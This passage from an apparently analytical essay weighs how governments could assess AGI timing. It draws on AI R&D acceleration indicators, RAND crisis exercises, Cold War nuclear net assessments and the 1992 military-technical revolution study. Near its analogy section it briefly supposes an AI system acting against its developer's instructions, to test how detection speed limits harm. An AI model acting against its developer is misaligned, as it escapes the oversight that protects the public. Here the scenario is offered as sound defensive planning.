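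Anthropic's safety policy contains an indicator of this kind, and its use in 2026 shows how such an indicator can fail. According to Cotra, the company reaches the threshold when it sees capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, though the company thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic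 risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

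Nobody can measure the pace of research well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. A sounder rule would specify who measures it and what happens when the range of estimates includes the threshold. A cautious government might treat the threshold as crossed unless an outside evaluator could rule it out. That would produce some false alarms, so it suits minor responses, such as a review, better than major ones.

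Indicators also become less useful over time. METR's time horizon, a widely used measure, is the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In the spring survey, experts and superforecasters expected the longest horizon at 80 percent success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

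Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that it is getting harder to keep such measures working. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures but could not determine the rate, because several different growth curves fitted the data well.

Even a perfect measurement may not show how close AGI is. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what time horizon a model would need before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. They added two cruder indicators, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. Revenue has no maximum, unlike a benchmark score, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to capability.

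### Plans that work at either date

A government could also look for a plan that does tolerably well whenever AGI comes. Suppose the government in the example can split its money between the two programmes, and each yields benefits in proportion to its funding. If it puts 29 percent into the slow programme and 71 percent into the fast one, it gets about 43 whether AGI comes early or late.

Anyone confident about the date gives up a lot for this protection. A government would give up 37 points or more by splitting the money if it accepted the panel's forecast, but only 9 if it put the chance of early AGI at 80 percent. Many real programmes also can't be split so neatly, since a half-built power station, for example, produces no electricity.

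It is better to start with measures that would help whenever AGI arrives. Contracts that let the government use private computing power in an emergency would be useful whether that happens in 2028 or 2045, as would officials who can evaluate a model without relying on its developer.

Contingency plans that are written but not carried out cost even less. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers recommend them for AI risk scenarios, so that officials can act quickly if one begins. They reason that evidence arrives late, so most early rules for AI will rest on projections, and a government that waits for the evidence may not have time to respond. A prepared plan lets leaders put off the expensive part of the decision. But plans become outdated, so someone has to check that the companies, laws and machines they mention still exist.

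### Rehearsing the crisis

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, officials practise responding to an acute crisis that is also a step on the way to transformative AI. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. The participants assess what the crisis means for American security, discuss options from their staffs, and recommend a response to the president.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one such crisis. In the opening turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

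Participants had to judge whether either claim was technically believable. They often favoured more investment and looser energy rules to help American companies, and some considered giving those companies classified data. They also argued over what the United States would lose if China reached AGI first. Those who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed up American work, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

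The recommendations depended on how much time participants thought they had, which depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

Six runs with invited participants can't show how a real cabinet would behave, and the scenario's 12-month deadline put pressure on them. It would be worth running the same crisis with deadlines of one, five and fifteen years to see which recommendations stay the same. Those would be good candidates for early action, and leaders could learn from the rest which decisions depend on the date. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the first to get AGI would have a lasting advantage. A net assessor could do much of that work before a crisis, at least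 by listing what would make an advantage last.

### Can a year-long assessment stay current?

An assessor who worked from January to December 2026 and settled the chapter on timing in the summer would have had to rewrite it. In January, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that companies would value above all their human programmers was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's dates barely moved in August. Even the most aggressive version of its model then gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The group now infers from METR's findings that this happened.

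Following every update would also be a mistake. Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates later over 2025, so an assessor who followed them would have changed direction twice in two years. The November revision also rests heavily on a single investigation of one company, much of which outsiders can't read.

A sensible compromise is to update different parts of the assessment at different speeds. A long study, taking a year or more, could cover things that change slowly, such as power supply. A short supplement on frontier capabilities and the pace of research could come out every quarter, with an extra issue when an agreed indicator moves. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published its findings a week later, so a small team with good access can answer a narrow question quickly. It would surely have taken much longer if it had also tried to cover China, the power grid and the armed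 forces.

AI tools could shorten the work further. They can already translate procurement notices, update trend lines and look for contradictions in a draft, and they may also help with forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes systems that guide a frontier model through a long research process before it gives a probability. One founder told Alexander that such a system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes this and similar stories, though founders whose systems lost money have less reason to say so.

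An AI system's success on a prediction market is only modest evidence that it can predict when AGI will arrive. Most bets on these markets settle within months, so the system and its builders can learn from mistakes, but no one has a track record of predicting AGI's arrival. An AI system might still be good at smaller questions that bear on the date, such as how many chips a factory will ship next year. It could also rerun the programme example whenever the answers changed and alert the assessor when the estimates crossed the threshold.

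There is also a conflict of interest, because the best tools come from the companies that an assessor would be studying. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI for the investigation, mostly for data analysis. This probably saved time, but a government assessor should repeat the important calculations with another company's model or by hand.

Faster analysis would not shorten the time an assessor needs to get security clearances, negotiate access to company data and agree on what to redact. A government that wanted quarterly updates would do better to keep a small cleared team at the leading companies than to renegotiate access for every study.

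## Cold War nuclear assessments as a precedent

Assessors have at least once told an American president that a technology could ruin both sides of a rivalry. On September 12, 1963, President Kennedy was told in a secret briefing that a full nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union between 1964 and 1968 would cause very severe damage and high casualties in both countries, even if the United States struck first. Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

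The briefing came from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small group under the NSC that wrote an annual report on nuclear war. Skypek traces US government net assessment back to this group. Its earlier reports had also described terrible destruction, yet several found that the United States would come out ahead. The subcommittee had described the shared danger for years before making it the main conclusion.

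### How the subcommittee simulated a war

A temporary version of the group began in January 1953, in the last days of the Truman administration, and President Eisenhower's NSC made it permanent in 1955. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff led it, and its other members included the heads of the Atomic Energy Commission and the civil defence agency. In his 1958 directive, which appears in the State Department's *NSC Report*, Eisenhower asked how much "direct injury" the Soviet Union could inflict on the continental United States in a general war. The directive covers only the Soviet attack, but from 1956 the staff also had instructions to study the American attack in detail.

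Most reports described a hypothetical war two or three years ahead. The staff chose the circumstances, above all how much warning American forces would get. They then worked out how many bombs each side would deliver, what the bombs would destroy, and how many people would die. According to a Joint Chiefs of Staff note on the 1956 report, one imagined exchange lasted 14 hours.

The staff could estimate how much a precaution would help by simulating the same war under different conditions. The declassified summaries appear in the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). In the 1957 report, a Soviet attack killed 85 million Americans, or 46 million if air defences were on high alert. Small details of the scenario also changed the results. In the same report, Soviet agents set off hidden bombs in New York and Washington at the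 start of the war. The explosions warned American bomber crews, who took off and destroyed the Soviet Union's remaining ability to attack the United States.

Secrecy limited the assessments even at this level. When Admiral Arthur Radford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, introduced the 1955 report to the NSC, he said it went further into highly classified intelligence than earlier reports had, but not as far as the general who directed the work had wanted, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 263d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955).

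### From prevailing to stalemate

The National Security Council's *1958 Report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* imagined a Soviet surprise attack in mid-1961. In this scenario, Soviet forces exploded 553 nuclear weapons on the United States and killed 50 million of its 179 million people. The American counterattack killed 196 million of the 952 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies within 30 days. The report concluded that the "balance of strength" would favour the United States.

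That verdict depended on the measure. The subcommittee was comparing nuclear forces and industrial capacity, and the Soviet Union fared worse on those. Its side also lost almost four times as many people, but the United States lost a larger share of its population, 28 percent against 21. None of these comparisons shows the total death toll, which was nearly 250 million.

Official policy at the time was to "prevail", which meant that the United States would survive as a nation while its enemies lost the will and ability to fight. In October 1959 the subcommittee's staff warned that this would become "questionable" once the Soviet Union had a force of long-range missiles. At Kennedy's first briefing, in July 1961, the estimate was 48 to 71 million American deaths, with 67 million dead in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China after a month. Kennedy said "And we call ourselves the human race"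 to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, possibly after this meeting.

Even so, the 1962 report, whose scenario was a war in Vietnam that spread to the Soviet Union and China in 1965, found that the net balance would favour the United States. A year later the subcommittee found no such advantage. The growth of Soviet forces surely explains some of the change, but the 1963 report also covered 1965, so that growth probably doesn't explain all of it. The public parts of the 1963 report stress the damage to each country, while those of the 1962 report stress whose armed forces would be stronger after the war, and a country could have the stronger forces and still be in ruins.

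### Why McNamara abolished it

The 1963 report was the last of the annual series. Officials had seen similar estimates of devastation year after year, and they asked the subcommittee to study how to manage crises and end wars instead. Colonel William Y. Smith, an assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought some readers might object that the subcommittee's study of how to end a nuclear war "makes the unreal seem possible" by suggesting that anyone could control such a war.

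Staff members interviewed senior officers in Western Europe for the final report in 1964. One American general questioned whether the allied forces in West Germany were in the right places to stop a Soviet attack. The report implied that defending Europe without nuclear weapons would be harder, and probably more expensive, than Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had been saying. James Goodby, who worked on the report, recalled that McNamara became "visibly angry" during the briefing and the next day proposed abolishing the subcommittee.

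In his memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara mentioned no disagreement. He argued that Pentagon offices were already doing the same work better, and that studies which had been valuable in 1958 now added little. Goodby was speaking fifty years later, but the two explanations are compatible, since a body whose studies add little is easier to close when it also annoys someone powerful. The subcommittee had survived telling two presidents that nuclear war would kill tens of millions of Americans, but it was closed after contradicting the defence secretary on his own policy.

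### What ONA compared

ONA took up the nuclear balance in the 1970s. It asked how the United States was doing in its long competition with the Soviet Union, which might or might not end in war. Skypek describes an August 1976 memorandum in which Marshall argued that the Soviet Union was eroding "assured destruction", the American ability to wreck Soviet society even after absorbing an attack. Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten American missiles in their silos. The Soviet government was also building shelters and underground command posts, spreading out its factories and storing grain, and a count of warheads would have shown almost none of these changes.

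Marshall also thought that Soviet planners probably calculated the balance differently, using other scenarios and measures of success. Schlesinger put him in charge of ONA in 1973 and asked for research on what impressed the Soviet leadership about American forces, as Balzer recounts in *Knowing Your Enemy* (2024). Marshall answered that the top leaders focused heavily on counterforce, the ability to destroy the other side's weapons.

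This was a better account of the opponent than the subcommittee had attempted. But the publicly known work was mostly about relative advantage. By the 1970s, the prospect that nuclear war would ruin both sides may have seemed too obvious to need another report.

### What Soviet officials said later

After the Cold War, ONA paid for a study that helps check American judgments of the period. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995) collects interviews with about twenty former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons officials. The interviews can be used to check American assessments in general, but they do not address ONA's balances by name. They also rely on memories of events up to thirty years old, from people who had reputations to protect.

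American analysts got some important things right. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear superiority, and it also wanted to avoid nuclear war. Its leaders had their own version of the 1963 briefing. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1972 exercise at which they heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of industry. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, "trembled" when asked to push a button and wanted to be sure it was only an exercise. A 1968 Defence Ministry study had already found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

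American and Soviet experts told their governments, within about five years of each other, that a nuclear war would be a disaster for their own countries. Both governments kept the findings secret. The claim that the country could survive such a war remained part of Soviet ideology, and in the late 1970s the American historian Richard Pipes argued that Soviet leaders believed they could win one.

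The biggest American error was to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness and miss how frightened Soviet officials were. Nearly all of those interviewed had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. They had noticed in satellite photographs that American missile silos stood close together and had little protection. This suggested to Soviet commanders that the missiles were meant for a first strike, since they would not survive long enough to strike back.

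American officials also came to think a Soviet pre-emptive strike was unlikely, when Soviet commanders had kept the option open for years. This mistake could have been the more dangerous one, because a president who put American forces on alert in a crisis to deter an attack might have convinced Moscow that the United States was about to strike.

Analysts also overestimated the Soviet military's say in how many missiles to build. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) describes a factory director who asked the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, to take a few dozen more missiles. When Ustinov asked what he would do with them, the director replied, "But if you don't, how will we feed the workers?" Ustinov took them. The story fits Marshall's view that organisations rarely behave like a single planner, but he was not entirely persuaded that industry had so much influence over the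 size of the force.

Hines had been an analyst in Washington in the 1980s, and he remembered how readers there could take a finding to mean its opposite. He had argued that Soviet planners were improving their conventional forces so that a war in Europe, if one came, would not have to become nuclear. To make the point, he overstated their readiness to attack. He later saw others cite his work as evidence that Soviet generals were reckless warmongers.

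### Restraint or more weapons?

The assessments led to both, sometimes through the same report. After the 1958 briefing, Eisenhower said there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure, and thought it would be wrong to plan for more than the report described. He asked which targets would best deter an attack. The subcommittee's staff compared military targets, cities and industry, and a mixture of the two. They recommended the mixture, with a 90 percent chance of achieving the required damage to each target.

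This became the starting point for SIOP-62, the first comprehensive American nuclear war plan. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives the plan's estimated toll as 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles. Together, these come to about 214 million deaths, slightly more than the 196 million in the report that had prompted Eisenhower's remark, although the two estimates may not have used the same method. Eisenhower's science adviser thought the high damage requirements were a sign of overkill.

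The 1963 finding did more for restraint, since Kennedy took it to mean that striking first no longer offered an advantage. But its influence was limited. American and Soviet ministers had already signed the treaty banning most nuclear tests on August 5, five weeks before the briefing, and the war plan kept an option to strike first if there was firm warning of a Soviet attack.

The reports' recommendations may be part of the reason. The 1957 report recommended missile defences, fallout shelters and more forces on constant alert, and later reports gave similar advice. These measures would have reduced American deaths. Agreements with the Soviet Union might have done so too, but a committee of military and civil defence officials was unlikely to propose them.

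ONA's work more clearly encouraged new weapons and targets. Watts told Skypek that the assessments it produced from 1977 to 1979 influenced Presidential Directive 59, which President Carter signed in July 1980. The directive called for more limited nuclear options and for targeting Soviet political and military leaders. According to Balzer, Marshall's finding about counterforce persuaded the Carter administration that it needed more counterforce capability, and Schlesinger's programmes supplied more accurate missiles.

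Balzer considers this a success. He argues that the new weapons exploited Soviet fears, drew money into air defence, and helped bring about the 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles. The treaty is evidence that a build-up can end in restraint. But the interviews suggest a drawback that Balzer hardly discusses. Missiles that can destroy silos and command posts are also suited to a first strike, which Soviet officials already expected. ONA had correctly identified a Soviet fear, and American policy then added to it.

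Hines thinks that errors in American assessments had little effect on the arms race, because factories and design bureaus influenced Soviet missile production more than American policy did. If so, the United States could not have slowed Soviet production much through restraint or steered it very precisely through pressure.

In one case, a warning of shared harm directly changed a leader's behaviour. In the early 1980s Fidel Castro pressed Moscow to take a harder line against Washington and suggested nuclear strikes. Burr and Savranskaya report that he stopped after Soviet officials briefed him on what strikes on the United States would do to Cuba's environment.

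### How far the analogy with AGI goes

The subcommittee had several advantages that an assessor of AGI would lack. The government owned every American nuclear weapon, and the officials in charge of them sat on the subcommittee or answered to someone who did. An AI version would need companies to take part.

The staff could also use established physics to estimate deaths if they knew how many bombs would arrive, how powerful they were and where they would land. Nobody has a similar way to use the number of chips in a data centre, or the number of copies of a model, to estimate the harm that a loss of control would cause.

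Every war the subcommittee imagined began with a decision to launch, and the 1963 report gave Kennedy a good reason not to launch. A loss of control over AI could begin without any such decision, in an ordinary training run or a company's internal research. A president who learned that a loss of control would ruin both countries would still have to work out which of many routine activities to stop, and what would be lost by stopping them.

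This also limits deterrence, because a threat of retaliation can discourage deliberate attacks but not accidents.

Assessors had evidence from Hiroshima and, by 1963, from hundreds of nuclear tests by the two governments, but they still missed a good deal. The subcommittee's summaries seldom mention mass fires, which can do far more damage than blast. Soviet military officials paid no attention to the environmental effects of nuclear war until the 1970s. If experts could underestimate the harm from a weapon tested so often, estimates of the harm from losing control of AGI, which has never happened, deserve much less confidence.

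*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI. The researchers regularly acknowledge that AI is software, that it develops unusually fast, that private companies lead the work, and that compliance with an agreement would be hard to verify. They also note that there is no consensus about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Some propose controlling chips as governments control uranium, but chips give off no radiation to detect, and uranium has no equivalent of model weights, which anyone can copy.

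Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences. Nuclear history offers concepts for describing a rivalry and examples of what fails. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting atomic energy under international control. One of the failures is the 1946 American plan for such control. In one scholar's reading, the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. This defence of the analogy is reasonable, but the review included only works that drew explicit lessons from the nuclear case, so most of their authors had presumably found the comparison worthwhile.

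The subcommittee's most useful practice for net assessment to borrow is probably changing one condition at a time. An assessor could imagine an AI system that starts acting against its developer's instructions, and compare the outcomes if the developer notices within an hour, a week or two months. The assessor could then repeat the comparison with critical networks isolated in advance, and record the harm to the United States and China separately. The totals would be little better than guesses, but the differences between runs might still show which precautions matter most, as the air defence figures did in 1957.

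The results should also be easier to share than a nuclear war plan. A summary of how much harm early detection prevents would reveal little about what either country's models can do, so American officials could show theirs to Chinese officials and ask for a similar summary in return.

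## The 1992 assessment of the military-technical revolution as a test

The Cold War nuclear assessors studied weapons that both sides already had. In 1991 ONA tried to describe a technological change in warfare still in its early stages, a task closer to assessing AGI. The resulting assessment, Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), circulated inside the Pentagon in July 1992, and a think tank published it ten years later. It is probably the office's best-known assessment, and enough time has passed to check it.

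Andrew Krepinevich, an Army lieutenant colonel on Marshall's staff, led the assessment. He had to judge whether precision weapons, sensors and computers were causing a military-technical revolution, a major change in warfare that comes from combining new technology with new operational concepts and organisations.

### The theory came from the rival

The idea came from Soviet officers, who wrote from the mid-1970s that warfare was about to change fundamentally for the third time in the century. Engines, aircraft and chemical weapons had started the first change, and nuclear weapons and missiles the second. The third would come from the reconnaissance-strike complex, a network that uses automated command to connect sensors with long-range precision weapons. For example, an airborne radar might spot a tank column far behind the front, and missiles would then scatter guided bomblets over it.

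Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, said in 1984 that such systems could make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive, which would bring them close to weapons of mass destruction (quoted in Watts 2011, *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*).

Much of the technology was American. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, combined several projects into a programme called Assault Breaker, meant to destroy Soviet reinforcements before they reached the front. American officials mostly saw the new weapons as a way to make up for NATO's smaller numbers. Soviet officers, who expected to be the targets, thought harder about where the technology might lead, but their country couldn't build it. According to *Cold War Computer Arms Race*, Ogarkov told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that the Soviet Union would never catch up in modern arms without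 an economic revolution, and perhaps a political one.

According to Adamski's *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, the CIA translated a major Soviet book on the military-technical revolution in 1974 and understood the reconnaissance-strike complex by the early 1980s. Yet American intelligence analysts concluded that the technologies involved, even in combination, would not revolutionise warfare in the foreseeable future. For about a decade, most analysts treated the writings of Soviet theorists as evidence of what the Soviet Union was planning or worrying about, and only a few asked whether the theorists were right.

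Marshall's office noticed the writings in the mid-to-late 1970s and at first also treated them as a sign of Soviet worry, which more American investment could increase. By 1987 Marshall had decided that the Soviet theorists were correct.

### How Krepinevich produced it

Marshall had hired Krepinevich to work on the military balance in Europe, but the fall of the Berlin Wall made that assessment pointless. On January 24, 1991, a week into the air war against Iraq, the two men discussed whether they would recognise a new "blitzkrieg" if they saw one. That August, Marshall formally proposed an assessment of the military-technical revolution. He wasn't sure it was possible, but his advisers thought the subject was too important to ignore.

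ONA usually relied on one person or a small group, often working with classified material. For this assessment, Marshall wanted many panels, with experts from inside and outside the Pentagon. They used very little classified information because they were mostly speculating about the future. He hoped the discussions would give people a shared vocabulary for talking about changes in warfare. The Pentagon still classified the finished assessment. It released a copy in 1997 after a request from the National Security Archive, but Marshall decided that parts should stay classified.

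The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992) includes the memorandum Marshall sent with the assessment. He reported "a surprising degree of consensus" that a revolution had begun, and attributed much of it to the Gulf War. The consensus is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Marshall had held this view for five years, his office formed the panels, and their members had just watched guided bombs work unusually well against a weak opponent.

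### Technology was the easy part

Krepinevich argued that new technology produces a revolution only when armed forces build it into military systems, find new ways of fighting with those systems, and reorganise to fight in those ways.

The technologies he had in mind were faster ways of gathering and sharing information, accurate long-range munitions, and computer simulation. He expected these to turn war into a contest between "hiders" and "finders", in which a force the enemy could locate would probably be destroyed. This would favor small, stealthy systems. Tanks, manned aircraft, large warships and large satellites were "sunset systems" that would gradually matter less.

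The new way of fighting would start with "information dominance", which means knowing far more about the enemy than the enemy knows about you. A force with that advantage could hit the enemy's most important targets almost simultaneously, without first defeating its army.

Krepinevich thought reorganising would be the hardest step, and his evidence came from the 1920s and 1930s. Like Marshall, he pointed to Germany's victory in 1940 over opponents with similar forces. *Cavalry to Computer*, a public version of the argument published in The National Interest in 1994, adds that both sides also had modern aircraft and radios. British strategists had been the first to describe much of the German way of fighting, but they did not get the British army to reorganise around it.

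The same thing happened at sea. Britain put its naval aircraft under the Royal Air Force rather than the navy, so its carrier aviation developed slowly. The US Navy judged its carriers by how many flights they could launch, which helped it build a fleet that could attack across the Pacific.

Krepinevich compared the position of the United States in 1992 to its position in the early 1920s, when it had no major enemy and a shrinking budget, and nobody knew where the new technology would lead. He suggested that the Gulf War might resemble the 1917 Battle of Cambrai, in which the British broke through the German lines with massed tanks but could not hold the ground they took.

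From this Marshall drew four issues for the secretary of defence:

- **Identifying innovations.** War games, field exercises and experimental units might show which new ways of fighting were worth pursuing.
- **Fostering them.** Officers with new ideas would need protection, promotion and career paths that led to the top.
- **Changing acquisition.** The Pentagon's buying system demanded precise requirements early on, when nobody could know them. Units needed small numbers of new weapons to experiment with.
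- **Involving allies.** The United States could develop the new capabilities with its allies, lend them some, or try to stay ahead of everyone.

These are questions, in keeping with Marshall's preference for diagnosis over recommendations. Krepinevich followed this preference less strictly. He listed three strategies for the United States (dominate nearly everything, dominate a few key areas, or wait and react) and called the second "probably the most prudent".

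### Scoring the claims

| Claim in 1992 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision weapons would become central | Their share of American air munitions used against Iraq rose from 8 percent in 1991 to about 65 percent in 2003 | Right |
| Commercial firms would increasingly develop the key technologies first | Commercial satellites supplied over 75 percent of the satellite capacity used by the air operations centre in the 2003 Iraq war | Right |
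| The American near-monopoly could last for a time, but not for good | No country had matched it by 2011, but China was building forces to keep American ships and aircraft away | Right |
| Germany and Japan already had the means to compete; China might in ten years or so | China became the main competitor | Partly right |
| Tanks, manned aircraft and large warships would become less central | All were still central in 2011 | Wrong or early |
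| Forces might become ten or more times as effective | Nobody agreed on a measure | Too vague |
| The change would take 10 to 20 years, "or longer" | No date could prove this wrong | Too vague |

The most successful prediction is also less simple than it looks. The guided share of munitions used by American aircraft rose from 8 percent in 1991 to 65 percent in 2003, but the number of guided weapons hardly changed, at roughly 18,000 in each war. The share rose because the air force and navy dropped far fewer unguided bombs, which cut the total from more than 230,000 munitions to fewer than 28,000. This fits the idea that accuracy can replace quantity, though the wars differed and Iraq was much weaker in 2003.

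A Pentagon advisory panel estimated that guided munitions destroyed 12 to 20 times as many targets per weapon as unguided ones. This doesn't confirm Krepinevich's claim about effectiveness, because he was writing about whole armed forces. A bomb that is twelve times as effective doesn't make an army twelve times as likely to win, or twelve times faster at winning.

In 2009 ONA held three workshops on how far the revolution had come, and experts disagreed. In 2008 Marshall had compared the American military's progress to the years between the world wars and said it was "not at 1930". One workshop participant put it in the early 1960s. Watts explains that they used different measures. The optimists counted guided weapons, while Marshall wanted to know whether American forces had changed enough to fight an opponent that also had them.

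Marshall's measure is probably the better one, because a revolution in warfare should change how capable opponents fight each other. But under that measure, nobody can show that the theory is wrong until two such opponents go to war. The predicted date also kept getting later. In 2011 Watts guessed that the armed forces would have to adapt within 15 to 20 years, which is about as far off as the change had seemed in 1992.

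The prediction about sunset systems may have been early. Watts thought that Chinese missiles could eventually make aircraft carriers obsolete, but in 2011 the Pentagon still planned to buy 2,443 F-35s, which are manned. In 2009 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, had cancelled a family of lighter army vehicles, partly because fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan had raised doubts that better information could replace heavy armour. The war in Ukraine has since given the prediction some support. Ukrainian missiles sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* in 2022, and cheap drones have destroyed many tanks, though both armies kept using tanks.

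The idea of information dominance has held up less well. Watts writes that battlefields in Iraq and Afghanistan were far from transparent, despite the Americans' enormous technical advantage. In 2009 militants in Iraq were watching video from American drones with software that cost as little as $25.95. Krepinevich had warned that decoys, weather and terrain would limit what sensors could find, but he still made information dominance the starting point for most of the operations he described.

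### What the critics got right

Cooper (1994), in *Another View of the Revolution in Military Affairs*, complained that people who agreed a revolution was under way disagreed about what it was, what was driving it and what it was for. Stephen Biddle, another critic, argued that no period in conventional warfare since 1918 counted as revolutionary under the usual definitions. If he is right, even the interwar years, which Krepinevich used as his benchmark, don't qualify.

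Krepinevich was honest in calling his suggestions tentative, but this makes them hard to check. A bolder claim, such as that the Army would have more missile units than tank units by 2012, would have been easy to check. It would probably have been wrong, but readers could have learned from the reasons it was wrong.

Cooper also thought that sensible opponents would avoid another Gulf War and turn to insurgency, terrorism or a quick seizure of territory. Echevarria (2011) argues in *Anticipating Contemporary War* that this is roughly what went wrong. The concepts from a decade of workshops and war games were of little use in Iraq and Afghanistan because they assumed that speed and precision could replace mass and that good information could remove most uncertainty.

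This criticism applies more strongly to what followed than to the 1992 text. Krepinevich thought the most formidable threat of the next 10 to 20 years might be a "Streetfighter State", which would use terrorism and insurgency, hide its forces among civilians, and try to make any war long and bloody. Although he imagined a government with nuclear weapons and missiles rather than insurgents like those in Iraq, he expected weaker opponents to fight in ways that precision weapons could not easily defeat.

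None of these judges is neutral. Watts, a former member of Marshall's staff, drew on workshops that ONA sponsored, and Krepinevich ran the think tank that published his review. Echevarria was writing for an Army audience and wanted to defend land forces against advocates of long-range strikes. Still, Watts reports a serious challenge to Marshall's view, and he and Echevarria both reject the idea that sensors can make war predictable, which gives their judgments some credibility.

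### Being right and being heeded

The vocabulary spread quickly. The strategist Colin Gray writes that the idea of revolutionary change had gripped the defence debate by 1993. William Perry, the defence secretary, set up a steering group under Marshall in early 1994, and NATO created a command for military transformation in 2003. ONA had already changed its term to "revolution in military affairs", because some readers of the first version thought it was all about technology.

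The new name didn't help much. American forces bought guided weapons and mostly used them to do familiar jobs more efficiently. Watts's example is a small robotic weapon that could circle an area, search for targets such as missile launchers, and attack them by itself. The developers seem to have got it working by 2005, but the Air Force dropped it because senior officers were uneasy about autonomous weapons. The Army cancelled its own version in 2010.

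In a 1994 memorandum published as *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), Marshall was willing to shrink the armed forces further to pay for long-term work on new ways of fighting. He also called the revolution "a hypothesis or conjecture". Officials who had to close bases and dismiss soldiers might reasonably have wanted a firmer basis for the cuts.

The office's influence also depended on who was secretary of defense. *The Office of Net Assessment and U.S. Defense Policy*, a thesis based on documents and interviews, suggests that the office had the most influence under Harold Brown and Donald Rumsfeld and the least under Caspar Weinberger and William Cohen. Cohen was secretary from 1997 to 2001, when interest in the revolution was high.

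Watts thinks the armed forces changed too little, while Echevarria thinks they believed too much. Both could be right, because officials took up the parts of the assessment about speed, precision and information, which justified weapons that many of them already wanted, and paid less attention to reorganisation and the Streetfighter State. Krepinevich's fullest warning about unconventional opponents comes near the end of the assessment. An assessor can't prevent selective reading, but could state each claim's main limit next to the claim.

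### Running the same exercise on AGI

An AGI version of the assessment should start with an agreed vocabulary, because participants' advice in RAND's AGI exercises depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Krepinevich's distinction between a technology and its use would help. A tax office with access to a very capable model still has to build it into a system that can read tax returns, decide to check every return instead of a sample, and change who has the authority to challenge a taxpayer. A country could have the best model and be slow at these other steps, so comparing only the models would be misleading, as counting tanks was in 1940.

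Open panels would also work, at least for questions about consequences. They would need economists, local officials and power engineers as well as soldiers. A small cleared group would have to collect the facts about unreleased models separately. The panels should include people from AI companies, who know the most about the technology but have a financial interest in what the government concludes. To avoid the weak consensus of 1992, the organisers could collect members' written estimates before the panels meet and publish the spread.

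The lesson about rivals' theorists may be the most useful. The Soviet officers lacked the technology but had good reason to think about what it would do to them, and American analysts read their work for years without learning much from it. Chinese writers are in a partly similar position, since their country is short of advanced chips. Some of them may understand the consequences of American models better than the models' developers do. Their work has to be translated, and someone has to be responsible for checking whether each important argument is true and for telling officials when it is.

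The panels should also ask whether the leader would gain from the revolution at all. Cooper's example was HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906. It made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own large fleet, so rivals could start almost level. Similarly, an American breakthrough that let everyone train excellent models with few chips might wipe out much of the advantage of the American lead in computing power.

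### Armed forces would not be in charge

Marshall assumed that a defence secretary could act on the four issues he raised. The secretary can promote officers, set up experimental units and buy weapons, but researchers at an AI company don't depend on the Pentagon for promotion.

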